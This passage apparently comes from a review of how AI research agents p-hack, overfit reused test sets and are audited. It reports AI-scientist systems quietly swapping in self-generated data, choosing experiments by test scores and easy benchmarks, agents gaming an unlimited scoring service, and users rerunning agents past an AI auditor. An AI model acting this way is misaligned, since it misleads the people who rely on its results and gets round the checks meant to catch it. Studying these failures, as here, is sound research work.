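According to the logs, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, and the gap developed as they reacted to what they found. One anti-immigration agent accepted a negative association, while a pro-immigration agent that saw essentially the same association suspected differences between countries and added controls. The agents then widened the gap on all four questions when they chose what to report.

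Reviewers found no major error in most of the reports. A separate AI reviewer passed 137 of 160, and a majority of three human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. The human experts often disagreed with one another, so "no major error" is a loose standard here, but reports from both camps passed at similar rates. The reviewers read only a summary of the chosen analysis, as a journal's readers would, so even a stricter reviewer could not have seen the 99 alternatives.

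Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used four language models to run 4,946 analyses of three datasets. An AI auditor checked the full transcript of each analysis for invented results, unsuitable methods and departures from the question. Some agents received a neutral prompt, some were told the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and some were told to look for specifications that supported it. The strongest version of that last instruction openly encouraged p-hacking.

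Depending on the dataset, the share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest instruction than under the prompt that called the hypothesis implausible. The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the three prompts that did not ask for a search, and 53% and 57% under the two that did. Screening therefore reduced this gap but did not eliminate it. A user could also get past the auditor by rerunning the agent. If 43% of runs under the strongest instruction pass, getting one that passes takes two or three attempts on average.

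In this experiment, merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had little effect, which seems to conflict with Miao and colleagues' result. The amount of search may explain the difference. Miao and colleagues required 100 specifications from every agent, and their gap was close to zero until the agents had results to react to. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu required only one finished analysis. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also used different models and prompts. If it is right, a user's stated opinion does more harm the longer an agent searches.

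### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

Agents can disagree even when they are not given a belief or put under pressure. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents identical instructions and ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The agents tested six hypotheses about whether market features had changed. The table shows the range containing the middle half of their estimates, in per cent per year.

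| Feature of the market | Middle half of estimates | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.74 to 1.70 | 2.43 |
| Quoted spread between buying and selling prices | −6.63 to −6.21 | 0.43 |
| Realized spread (the trader's gross profit) | 2.33 to 7.61 | 5.28 |
| Daily trading volume | −4.60 to 6.09 | 10.69 |
| Volatility within the day | 3.00 to 3.54 | 0.54 |
| Effect of trades on prices | −13.23 to −2.89 | 10.34 |

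Nearly all the disagreement about trading volume came from whether agents measured it in dollars or in shares. Ninety agents used dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while sixty counted shares and found a decline of nearly 5%. Both answers can be correct, because the dollar value of trading can rise while the number of shares traded falls. The disagreement reflects a vague question, and no significance threshold would have reduced it. A precise definition helps only if it settles every important choice. The instructions defined both kinds of spread, but the definition of the realized spread compared the trade price with a price "some time after the trade", with no set interval, and the agents' estimates of it varied widely.

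Gao and Xiao then tried two ways to make the agents' estimates agree. Written criticism from two AI reviewers left the spread of estimates essentially unchanged. Showing each agent the five highest-rated reports cut the spread by 80% to 99% among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, but the agents were largely copying those reports. Of 87 agents that had measured market efficiency by autocorrelation (how far each price change predicts the next), 62 switched to the variance-ratio measure used in top reports. On two of the six hypotheses the spread grew, because the reports introduced methods that only some agents adopted.

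Agreement reached this way is not independent evidence. If the five top reports had all counted shares, many more agents might have concluded that trading volume was falling. A laboratory that runs several agents and treats their agreement as confirmation therefore has to keep them from reading one another's work. Gao and Xiao isolated their agents in separate containers after agents in a trial run looked at other agents' files.

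### Selective reporting by AI-scientist systems

Some systems carry out a whole project, from the idea to the written paper, and choose which experiments to report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source examples, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. It used an invented task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have learned the answers from its training data.

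To test for selective reporting, they set a trap in the step where each system picks its best experiment:

1. They let the system run a project and took five experiments from its log, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test data alike.
2. They made a second copy of the five and reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score now had the worst test score.
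3. They asked the system's own selection step to choose from each set, in 200 trials per set.

A system that ignored test scores would choose the same experiments from both sets. Neither did.

| System | Experiment chosen | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst on validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best on validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
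| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst on validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The reversed scores were an extreme case, since models with good validation results rarely have terrible test results, and a careful person might also hesitate over such an experiment. The trap shows that test scores influence the choice of model, but not how much this inflates the results in a typical paper. If five equally good models each scored about 80% on the 10,000 test examples, choosing the highest score would add about half a percentage point to the reported accuracy.

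The researchers also checked whether the two systems trained on test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that an honest method could score no more than about 80% or 70%. They found no case of either system training on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 scored between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs because it had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it had generated itself. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two of 20 runs. Agent Laboratory's papers did not disclose the substitutions, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes omitted them too.

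The agents' choice of benchmarks was also open to bias. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each of 20 benchmarks, 47% of its choices came from the easiest fifth, compared with 18% when it could not see these scores. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four benchmarks on the list, regardless of difficulty.

This is the study behind a *Science* news report of May 2026 on AI agents that fabricate data and p-hack. Library Learning Space (2026) reproduces the report's opening, which mentions the same two systems and a conference talk by Shah, and notes that the results had already appeared as a preprint. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* summarises the report and adds that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. The paper supports the narrower claim that agents changed datasets without disclosing it, in one case with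 faster prototyping recorded in the log as the reason. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that the findings should be taken seriously and that such systems already carry warnings about the need for human oversight.

Luo and colleagues also measured how easily a reviewer could spot these problems. For each of four problems, they assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed, and asked another language model to identify the flawed ones. The model first saw only the paper, then the paper with the logs and code.

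| Problem | Correct, paper alone | Correct, with logs and code | Flawed projects caught, with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
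| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

The reviewer did no better than chance when it saw only the paper. Access to the logs and code helped considerably, but a 30% false alarm rate would be a burden in practice. If one project in ten were flawed, only about 22% of flagged projects would actually be flawed. The researchers planted some of the flaws by editing code and logs, and naturally occurring flaws could be harder or easier to find.

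### Choices that an error budget does not count

Alpha-investing, LORD and the other online rules set a threshold for each test that an agent declares, but the agents in these experiments made most of their choices before declaring a test. Suppose an agent runs 100 independent analyses of pure noise and enters only the best one in LORD, so the ledger records a single test. At the first threshold in Sargsyan's trace, 0.00027, a false finding should pass about once in 3,700 campaigns. Choosing the best of 100 raises this to about once in 38.

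Declaring every analysis the agent ran would help but not solve the problem. Some of the agents that Gunsilius and colleagues studied corrected their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but their error rates were still too high. As in Feldman's diet example, the agents had looked at the data before deciding which analyses to try, so different data would have led them to try different analyses.

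Fixing the question in advance is also not enough. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu told every agent which quantity to estimate, and the agents still disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. Miao and colleagues also fixed the quantity and found a similar gap between beliefs. To describe the test the agent actually ran, the ledger entry would have to include the exclusions, control variables, model and standard-error method, all settled before the agent saw any outcomes. Alternatively, the agent can explore freely, then freeze one analysis and run it on fresh data.

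After the tests, the agent also decides which results to report and what they mean. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post for software developers, describes a study in which a prompt that favoured the hypothesis raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. According to the post, the agent kept the same statistical analysis but changed which results it reported. This second-hand account should carry little weight by itself, but the mechanism is plausible, and an error budget that records only p-values would not detect it.

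The data can also depend on undeclared choices. Researchers increasingly use language models to label texts and then test hypotheses on the labels. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that a researcher can adjust the prompt, the model's settings or the output format until the desired result appears. They propose registering the analysis in advance for the next model. The researcher could not have based these choices on a later model's labels, so the new labels give some of the protection that fresh data would. But the texts are the same, so any accidental pattern in them would remain.

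### Using reruns to expose the alternatives

Because agents can run many analyses with little effort, researchers can also use them to map the results a search could have found. Miao and colleagues collected more than 6,000 specifications from agents with positive, negative and neutral views of immigration, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. About 71% of these gave a negative estimate. The conclusions depended heavily on how the agent measured immigration. Using the number of immigrants in a country favoured negative conclusions, while using the number arriving favoured positive ones. Pro-immigration agents were about twice as likely as anti-immigration agents to use arrivals.

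From such a collection they calculate an m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. If T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the collection and t is the reported result,

m = 2 × min{ Pr(T ≤ t), Pr(T ≥ t) }.

An m-value compares a result with those from other analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value compares it with results the same analysis might give on new data. One human team had reported an effect 12.2 standard errors below zero. Its m-value was 0.03, so only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses gave a result as negative. Of all the human results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' analyses. Of the statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05.

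For this question, the choice of analysis affected the estimates more than sampling error did. The range covering the central 95% of the agents' estimates was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. Running all the analyses cost about $100, far less than recruiting dozens of research teams would.

A small m-value is a warning, not proof of an error. An unusual analysis may be the only one that handles a problem in the data correctly, and a common analysis may repeat a mistake that all the agents share. Shared habits are a concern because all 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a straight-line trend over time, and none used the period-to-period changes that human researchers often choose. Choices also differed between the two Claude models. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used variance ratios. A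 collection built with one model could therefore make another model's ordinary choice look extreme. This risk seems modest for the immigration data, where a collection built with GPT-5.4 put 93% of the results on the same side of 0.05 as the original did.

Reruns can also test a published result. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu gave agents the documented method of one human team from the study of football referees and let them make any choices the team had not documented. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices made little difference. If the estimates had scattered, the logs would have shown which choices were responsible. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, expresses doubt that readers will know what to conclude from such exercises and concern that nuance will be lost. The trading-volume result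 supports that concern, because averaging the dollar and share estimates would give a figure that answers neither question.

None of these maps restores the meaning of a p-value. Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that does, by replaying the agent:

1. The agent finishes its work and reports an analysis, its code and a p-value, u.
2. The researcher draws many smaller random samples from the data, runs the code on each and separates the samples with p-values of at most u from the rest.
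3. The researcher resets the agent and runs it on samples from both groups with the original prompt, recording how often it chooses the same analysis again.
4. The researcher divides the rate of choosing it on the favourable samples by the overall rate, and multiplies u by this ratio.

Suppose the reported p-value is 0.02, and the agent chooses the same analysis on 60% of the favourable samples and 20% of the others. Its overall rate is 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 20%, or 20.8%. The ratio of 60% to 20.8% is about 2.9, and multiplying the reported p-value by this ratio gives a corrected p-value of 0.058. An agent that chooses the same analysis regardless of the results has a ratio of 1, so its p-value doesn't change.

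The correction follows from Bayes' rule. A p-value of 0.02 describes how often a result this strong would appear by chance across all possible datasets. But a reader sees the analysis only if the agent chose it, so the relevant datasets are those on which the agent would choose it. If the agent chooses the analysis 2.9 times as often when its result is strong as it does overall, strong results are 2.9 times as common among those datasets as among all datasets.

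In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to near 5%. The agents' own accounts did not reliably indicate how much correction they needed. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol had a ratio of nearly 2, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time.

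The method needs an agent that behaves similarly on small and large samples, and more replays cannot correct a mismatch. The agent must also return to the same analysis fairly often. With a request such as "find me something interesting", it might take a great many replays to see any particular analysis twice. The prompt must not depend on the data, so the correction does not cover a researcher who reads the result and rewrites the instructions. A long campaign has the same problem because each new prompt contains the results of earlier experiments, so a laboratory would have to replay the campaign from its first step to correct the hundredth finding.

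## Records of long reuse: benchmarks, competitions and public scientific datasets

People reused test sets and surveys for years before research agents existed, usually without adding noise, setting error budgets or limiting feedback. In image recognition, a decade of tuning on the same test images did little visible harm. In health research, fewer than half of 28 published associations with depression remained significant when reviewers corrected them for multiple testing. Agents now work on both kinds of data, so the reasons for this difference matter.

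### Rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are sets of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. Many researchers tuned their models directly on the test images, so their reported progress could have been overfitting. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedures as closely as they could. They took 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the same source as the originals and 10,000 new ImageNet images from the photo site Flickr, with upload dates similar to those of the originals. People then checked the images using the original labelling instructions.

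Accuracy on new test images was lower than on the original ones by about 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet. Sampling error could explain only about one point. The rest had to come from adaptation to the original test images or from the new images being harder.

Recht and colleagues separated these two causes by comparing models from different years. Later models lost the least accuracy on the new tests, whereas they should have lost the most if adaptation were the cause, because they had been developed through more tuning on the same images. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

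These slopes are weaker evidence than they look, because a harder test spreads out scores that were close to 100%, which could hide some overfitting. A simple model from the same paper, which assigns each image a difficulty and each classifier a skill, provides a check. In its simplest form, a harder test lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) by the same amount for every classifier, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The predictions below set that amount from the first classifier in each group.

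| Test set | Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Predicted from difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | (sets the difficulty) |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | (sets the difficulty) |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
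| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 73.7% |

Harder images explain almost the whole pattern on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the later models score 1.0 to 1.5 points below the prediction. A little overfitting may contribute to this gap, though sampling error could account for much of it.

Recht and colleagues confirmed in another experiment how sensitive accuracy is to the choice of images. They made three correctly labelled versions of the new ImageNet test, which differed in how often workers had picked each image as an example of its class. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version with the least popular images and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most popular ones.

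The design cannot detect overfitting that inflates every model's score by the same amount. Detecting it would require a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first and kept hidden while people used the first.

### Public and final scores on Kaggle

The competition website Kaggle routinely splits its test data in two. It shows participants their scores on the public part throughout the contest and ranks them at the end on the private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

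The most detailed analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. Public and private scores were close in all but one, which had not split its test data randomly. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the two scores differed by about one percentage point in two of the four largest competitions, and in one of those the private scores were higher.

The most heavily entered competition received 35,247 submissions (k) and had 249,344 public test examples (n). At the worst-case rate for exact answers, √(k/n), the error could have reached 38 points, compared with 0.6 points at the rate for questions fixed in advance. Even the best submissions had nearly equal public and private scores. The competition also received far more submissions than the hundreds of experiments reported in research agents' campaigns. But those submissions came from many teams that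 could not see one another's code, whereas an agent can use every score it has received to plan its next experiment.

In a stricter test, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as those they saw. Large gaps were more common than expected by chance, especially among top submissions. The researchers suggest this is partly because the submitted models are similar, while the calculation treats each submission as if it had its own random split. With hundreds of thousands of examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

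Five accuracy competitions had large average gaps. One was the competition with the non-random split, three had a public or private set of at most 209 examples, and the fifth drew about 4,000 examples from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. The ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest, had far fewer. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), its organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If 10,000 equally good systems each solved half of such tasks on average and made independent errors, the highest score would be about 69% by chance.

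*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic and concludes that participants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. Some of its evidence comes from competitions chosen for having the largest gaps, and that evidence shows that overfitting can happen but not how common it is. One clear case is a contest with close to 2,000 participants to detect the Higgs boson in particle-physics data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team leading the public ranking finished eighth on the private data. The team had said that it adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, which is close to what a research agent does. This contest used a specialized measure that the Kaggle analysis did not cover.

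### Three explanations for the missing overfitting

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that test sets can be reused more because the models people try on them make similar mistakes. Two classifiers with 75% accuracy and independent errors would both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of images. If they match on 85% instead, a sample that happens to favor one tends to favor the other, and chance differences between their scores shrink by about 37%. If every pair of models matched this closely, a laboratory could try several million models chosen in advance before luck inflated the best score as much as it would with a thousand models with independent errors.

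Mania and colleagues found this similarity among image classifiers and left open whether it holds elsewhere. Kaggle participants used many kinds of models and overfitting was still rare, so similarity may not be the whole explanation. However, many participants used the same software libraries, which could make their models more alike than they appear.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, argue that reusing a test set causes less overfitting when there are more possible labels. With two classes, a random guesser is right half the time, and its score on 50,000 images varies by about 0.22 percentage points. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it is right on one image in a thousand and its score varies by about 0.014 points, so each score reveals much less about the correct labels. They proved limits on how much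 an analyst with no prior knowledge of the labels can overfit, and *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later worked out the maximum amount.

Real analysts have prior knowledge. A good classifier may narrow an image down to two breeds of dog, which brings the problem closer to the two-class case. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt tested attacks that use a classifier in this way. The number of classes also cannot explain why the 40 Kaggle competitions scored by AUC, a measure normally used for two-class problems, showed the same general pattern as the others.

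The third explanation is that successful models have short descriptions. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, start from the description-length bound, which limits overfitting on N test examples to about √(k/N) for a model described in k bits. Counting a network's parameters or lines of code makes this bound useless, so Arora and Zhang count only what they would have to tell an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. The expert already knows the methods of that time, so the description needs to include only the newer choices.

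A description of 500 bits would limit the error to about 6 points on 50,000 images and 13 points on 10,000. These limits rule out very large errors but are much looser than the gaps of about one point on Kaggle. In an experiment by Bertran and colleagues, fresh agents rebuilt models from 32-token descriptions, which supports the idea that good strategies are simple. However, a language model is an imperfect stand-in for the sleeping expert, because its training data may include years of papers about which methods scored well on the benchmark.

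### A surge of papers from one health survey

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects interviews, examinations and laboratory tests from about 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle. The data are public, and free software can load them directly into an analysis program. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) identified 341 papers in 147 journals that used the survey to link a single predictor with a health condition. An average of four appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

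The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but the researchers could not tell which papers had used them. They also suspect paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fabricated manuscripts.

Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers that each reported a significant association with a factor such as vitamin C intake, blood cadmium or muscle mass. None corrected for the tests in the other papers. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 results as one set and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that is valid under any dependence among the tests. After this correction, 13 of the 28 associations remained significant.

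The result depends on the choice of correction. All 28 p-values were below 0.05, so the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would have kept them all. That procedure assumes that the list includes failed tests, but these papers reported only successes. Benjamini–Yekutieli makes the threshold about 3.9 times stricter, which here is equivalent to assuming that researchers ran 110 tests and published 28. The same 13 would remain under Benjamini–Hochberg for any total between roughly 95 and 325 tests. A total in that range is plausible because a recent survey had over 700 variables.

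The p-values also suggest that not all the papers' findings were due to chance. If no association were real, only about one in fifty significant results would have a p-value below 0.001, but 12 of the 28 did. Those 12 are unlikely to be due to chance. They may still mislead, because depression can reduce physical activity as well as the reverse, and no correction for multiple testing can determine which causes which. The 15 that failed had p-values between 0.008 and 0.044, where most chance findings would also fall, so they could be false, or real but weak.

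Researchers also chose which years to analyse. Of 14 papers on one marker of inflammation, ten used only part of the available data. Two of these linked the marker to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other using data from 2017 to 2020, although data existed from 1999 to 2020. A researcher can choose 55 different runs of one or more consecutive surveys from the ten conducted between 1999 and 2018. Researchers may have had good reasons for some choices, but they rarely state them in their papers.

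Several groups often published the same analysis. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* found 411 NHANES papers that had the same predictor and outcome as at least one other. The number of such papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Papers that analyse the same participants share the same sampling error, so six of them with the same finding are not six independent confirmations.

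### Correcting for other people's tests

A researcher who downloads a public dataset normally corrects only for their own tests. Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, argue that this makes no sense, because a hundred tests would need correction if one team ran them all but not if a hundred teams ran one each. To measure the effect of this practice, they used brain scans from the Human Connectome Project to test 182 behavioural measures against the thickness of 68 brain regions (12,376 tests), treating each behavioural measure as a separate paper.

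They compared three ways to correct across papers. Alpha-spending and alpha-investing each used half of the remaining error budget on every new paper. Their proposal, alpha-debt, set the threshold for the i-th paper at 0.05/i. In the table, a false-discovery-rate procedure corrects for the 68 tests within each paper, and the last three rows are averages over 100 random orders.

| Correction across papers | Positive findings | Papers with a positive finding |
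|---|---|---|
| All tests corrected together | 2 | 2 |
| None | 44 | 30 |
| Alpha-debt | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Alpha-spending | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Alpha-investing | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Thompson and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that false positives caused the increase from 2 positive papers to 30. If no relationship were real, about 5% of the 182 papers, or nine, would report a finding by chance. Some of the other positive papers may report real relationships too weak to survive a correction for 12,376 tests, or the behavioural measures may be so closely related that one chance pattern appeared in many papers.

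Alpha-spending requires the team that collected the data to use a stricter threshold from the start, which discourages sharing. Alpha-debt lets that team use the full 0.05, and later researchers need to know only how many analyses came before theirs, but the permitted error keeps growing. After 182 analyses that each test one true null hypothesis, the chance of at least one false positive could reach 29%.

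Alpha-investing needs every test result, in the order the tests were run. If researchers report only their successes, the budget in the shared ledger keeps growing, and thresholds become more lenient when they should become stricter. All three schemes also give an advantage to whoever tests first. When Thompson and colleagues placed the likely real findings early in the sequence, alpha-spending found an average of 2.6 of them instead of 0.3.

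### 651 economics papers written by agents

In the Social Catalyst Lab's Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, agents work without human guidance to estimate the effects of policies from real data and write complete economics papers. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) reproduces the start of a post in which the economist Scott Cunningham describes collecting all 651 of the project's papers. He wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had p-hacked.

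A common check for p-hacking is to look for a cluster of t-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) slightly above 2. A t-statistic of about 2 corresponds to p = 0.05, so results should cluster there if researchers adjust their analyses until they just reach significance. Cunningham found such a cluster and, on 27 March 2026, reported it as evidence of p-hacking.

Three days later, Cunningham withdrew the claim. According to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a digest of Cunningham's newsletter, a reader's question led to the discovery that rounding had produced the spike. Cunningham had calculated the t-statistics from the rounded figures printed in the papers. If a paper prints an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, the ratio is exactly 2, but the unrounded t-statistic could be anywhere from 1 to 5. The bunching ratio compares results on either side of the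 threshold. Leaving out the values of exactly 2 reduced it from 1.52 to 1.02, which means almost no bunching.

Human economists appear to do worse on this measure. In *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues found significant bunching in initial journal submissions, before reviewers could have influenced the results.

However, agents could p-hack without causing bunching. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, explains that p-hacking causes bunching only when it is slow, meaning that each new analysis changes the p-value a little and the researcher stops just past the threshold. A researcher who tries very different analyses can jump from p = 0.4 to p = 0.003, which causes no bunching. In the blog's simulation, both kinds of p-hacking raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%. Agents can easily try very different analyses, so a test for bunching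 could miss much of their p-hacking.

In a later experiment by Cunningham, described in Personal Learnings, 300 Claude agents analysed minimum-wage data, some primed to expect job losses. The primed agents switched statistical methods, extended the study period and dropped analyses that contradicted the expected answer. The test could miss this kind of search. The changes appeared in the session logs, but a journal's reviewers would not have seen them.

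### Why reuse harmed surveys more than benchmarks

ImageNet accuracy rose by 26 points from AlexNet to the best model that Recht and colleagues tested, roughly a hundred times the sampling error on the original 50,000 images. By contrast, many of the NHANES associations were only two or three standard errors from zero, so chance or a favorable choice of years could produce them.

The chance that an idea works also differs by field. In machine learning, combining tricks from earlier work is relatively likely to succeed, according to *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*. A survey with 700 variables has hundreds of thousands of pairs to test, many of which are not meaningfully related.

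A Kaggle participant who overfits the public data loses places when the private scores appear, but researchers who publish analyses of survey data face no similar check. NHANES could support one because it recruits new participants for every cycle. Researchers could test an association found in data up to 2020 on the 2021–2023 data, which became available in September 2024. Suchak and colleagues note that a test of an earlier finding on another dataset may not need a false-discovery correction. Kaggle also keeps the scores of failed submissions, whereas a researcher who finds no association usually has little to publish.

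The good record of benchmarks therefore applies mainly to large improvements measured on large test sets. An agent seeking a half-point improvement on 10,000 examples is in a situation more like that of the NHANES researchers, because a gain that small may be less than two standard errors.

Nobody knows how many tests researchers have run on public surveys, so nobody can calculate what share of the published findings is false. Twenty-eight significant results could come from 28 tests of real effects or, if one ignores how small some of the p-values are, from 560 tests at the 0.05 level where no effect exists. An agent's session logs can show how many tests it ran, but not how many other people have run on NHANES since 1999.

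## Case reports from laboratories running automated researchers

Some AI laboratories have let agents do research for days with little supervision and then published what happened. Their reports describe real projects, including unforeseen tricks for raising a score. The reports are weaker evidence of how often such tricks produce false findings, because each laboratory ran only a few searches and chose its own measures of success.

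### Unlimited submissions to a scoring service

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic tested nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 on a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The problem is how to train a strong model on the imperfect labels of a weak one. Researchers study it as a smaller version of a problem people may one day face, that of training systems more capable than themselves.

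They measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the weak model scores 65% and the strong model would score 85% if trained on the correct labels. A strong model that scores 75% after training on the weak model's labels has recovered 0.5 of the gap. On a task about which chatbot replies people prefer, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

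The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a remote service as often as they liked and get a score back each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, so 0.97 was measured on data the agents had queried throughout the search. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds (starting points for the chance elements of training), kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation of models. The scores also leaked some of the hidden labels.

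Training with many seeds can also make a result more reliable. In one of their best methods, the agents trained 16 versions of a model and averaged the predictions. Averaging reduces the influence of luck, which increases when the best-scoring version is picked instead.

Lucky seeds alone probably explain only a small part of the improvement from 0.23 to 0.97. In the example above, each percentage point of accuracy corresponds to 0.05 of the gap. With 2,000 test examples, the standard error would be about one point, so the luckiest of a thousand equally good models would score about three points too high, or about 0.16 of the gap. Leaked labels and repeated selection over several generations could inflate the result further, so the true figure could still be well below 0.97.

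Capping submissions helped only when the cap was very tight, about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser caps, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and the same tricks reappeared. This fits the theorems on adaptive questions, in which an analyst can overfit using only a few bits from each answer.

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on new datasets, allowing only the settings to change. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse for code. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Anthropic's production training system, a method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original search gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they drew too weak a signal from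 the model, so this one trial does not prove the method fails at scale.

New test data can also share a flaw with the old. On the mathematics task, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct, so they could score well without solving the problem of weak labels. Such shortcuts also worked on separate test data that the researchers had deliberately made different from the training data. The researchers therefore ran the main search on the chat task, where they had found fewer such patterns.

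### Frozen descriptions and an audit kept for the end

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described a second Anthropic project with much stricter rules. It covered ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train a small model out of the behaviour. The procedure was as follows:

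1. The agent describes its method in a short paper before training. The system freezes this text and later publishes it unchanged beside the result.
2. One AI monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy a stronger model. Another checks that the code matches the description.
3. The agent submits a trained model, and a separate program scores it on three to five benchmarks. The agent sees the scores but none of the test questions.
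4. The data for one further benchmark sit in a user account that the agents cannot open. The researchers take the leading methods and choose the one that scores best on this held-out benchmark.
5. The chosen method goes through Petri, an automated audit in which a language model invents conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour and then grades the replies.

Submitting a model instead of predictions makes it harder to extract labels from the scores. The frozen description stops an agent from inventing a reason for a result after seeing it. Because the researchers did not use the audit to select anything, the chosen method's audit result does not have the upward bias that comes from picking the highest score.

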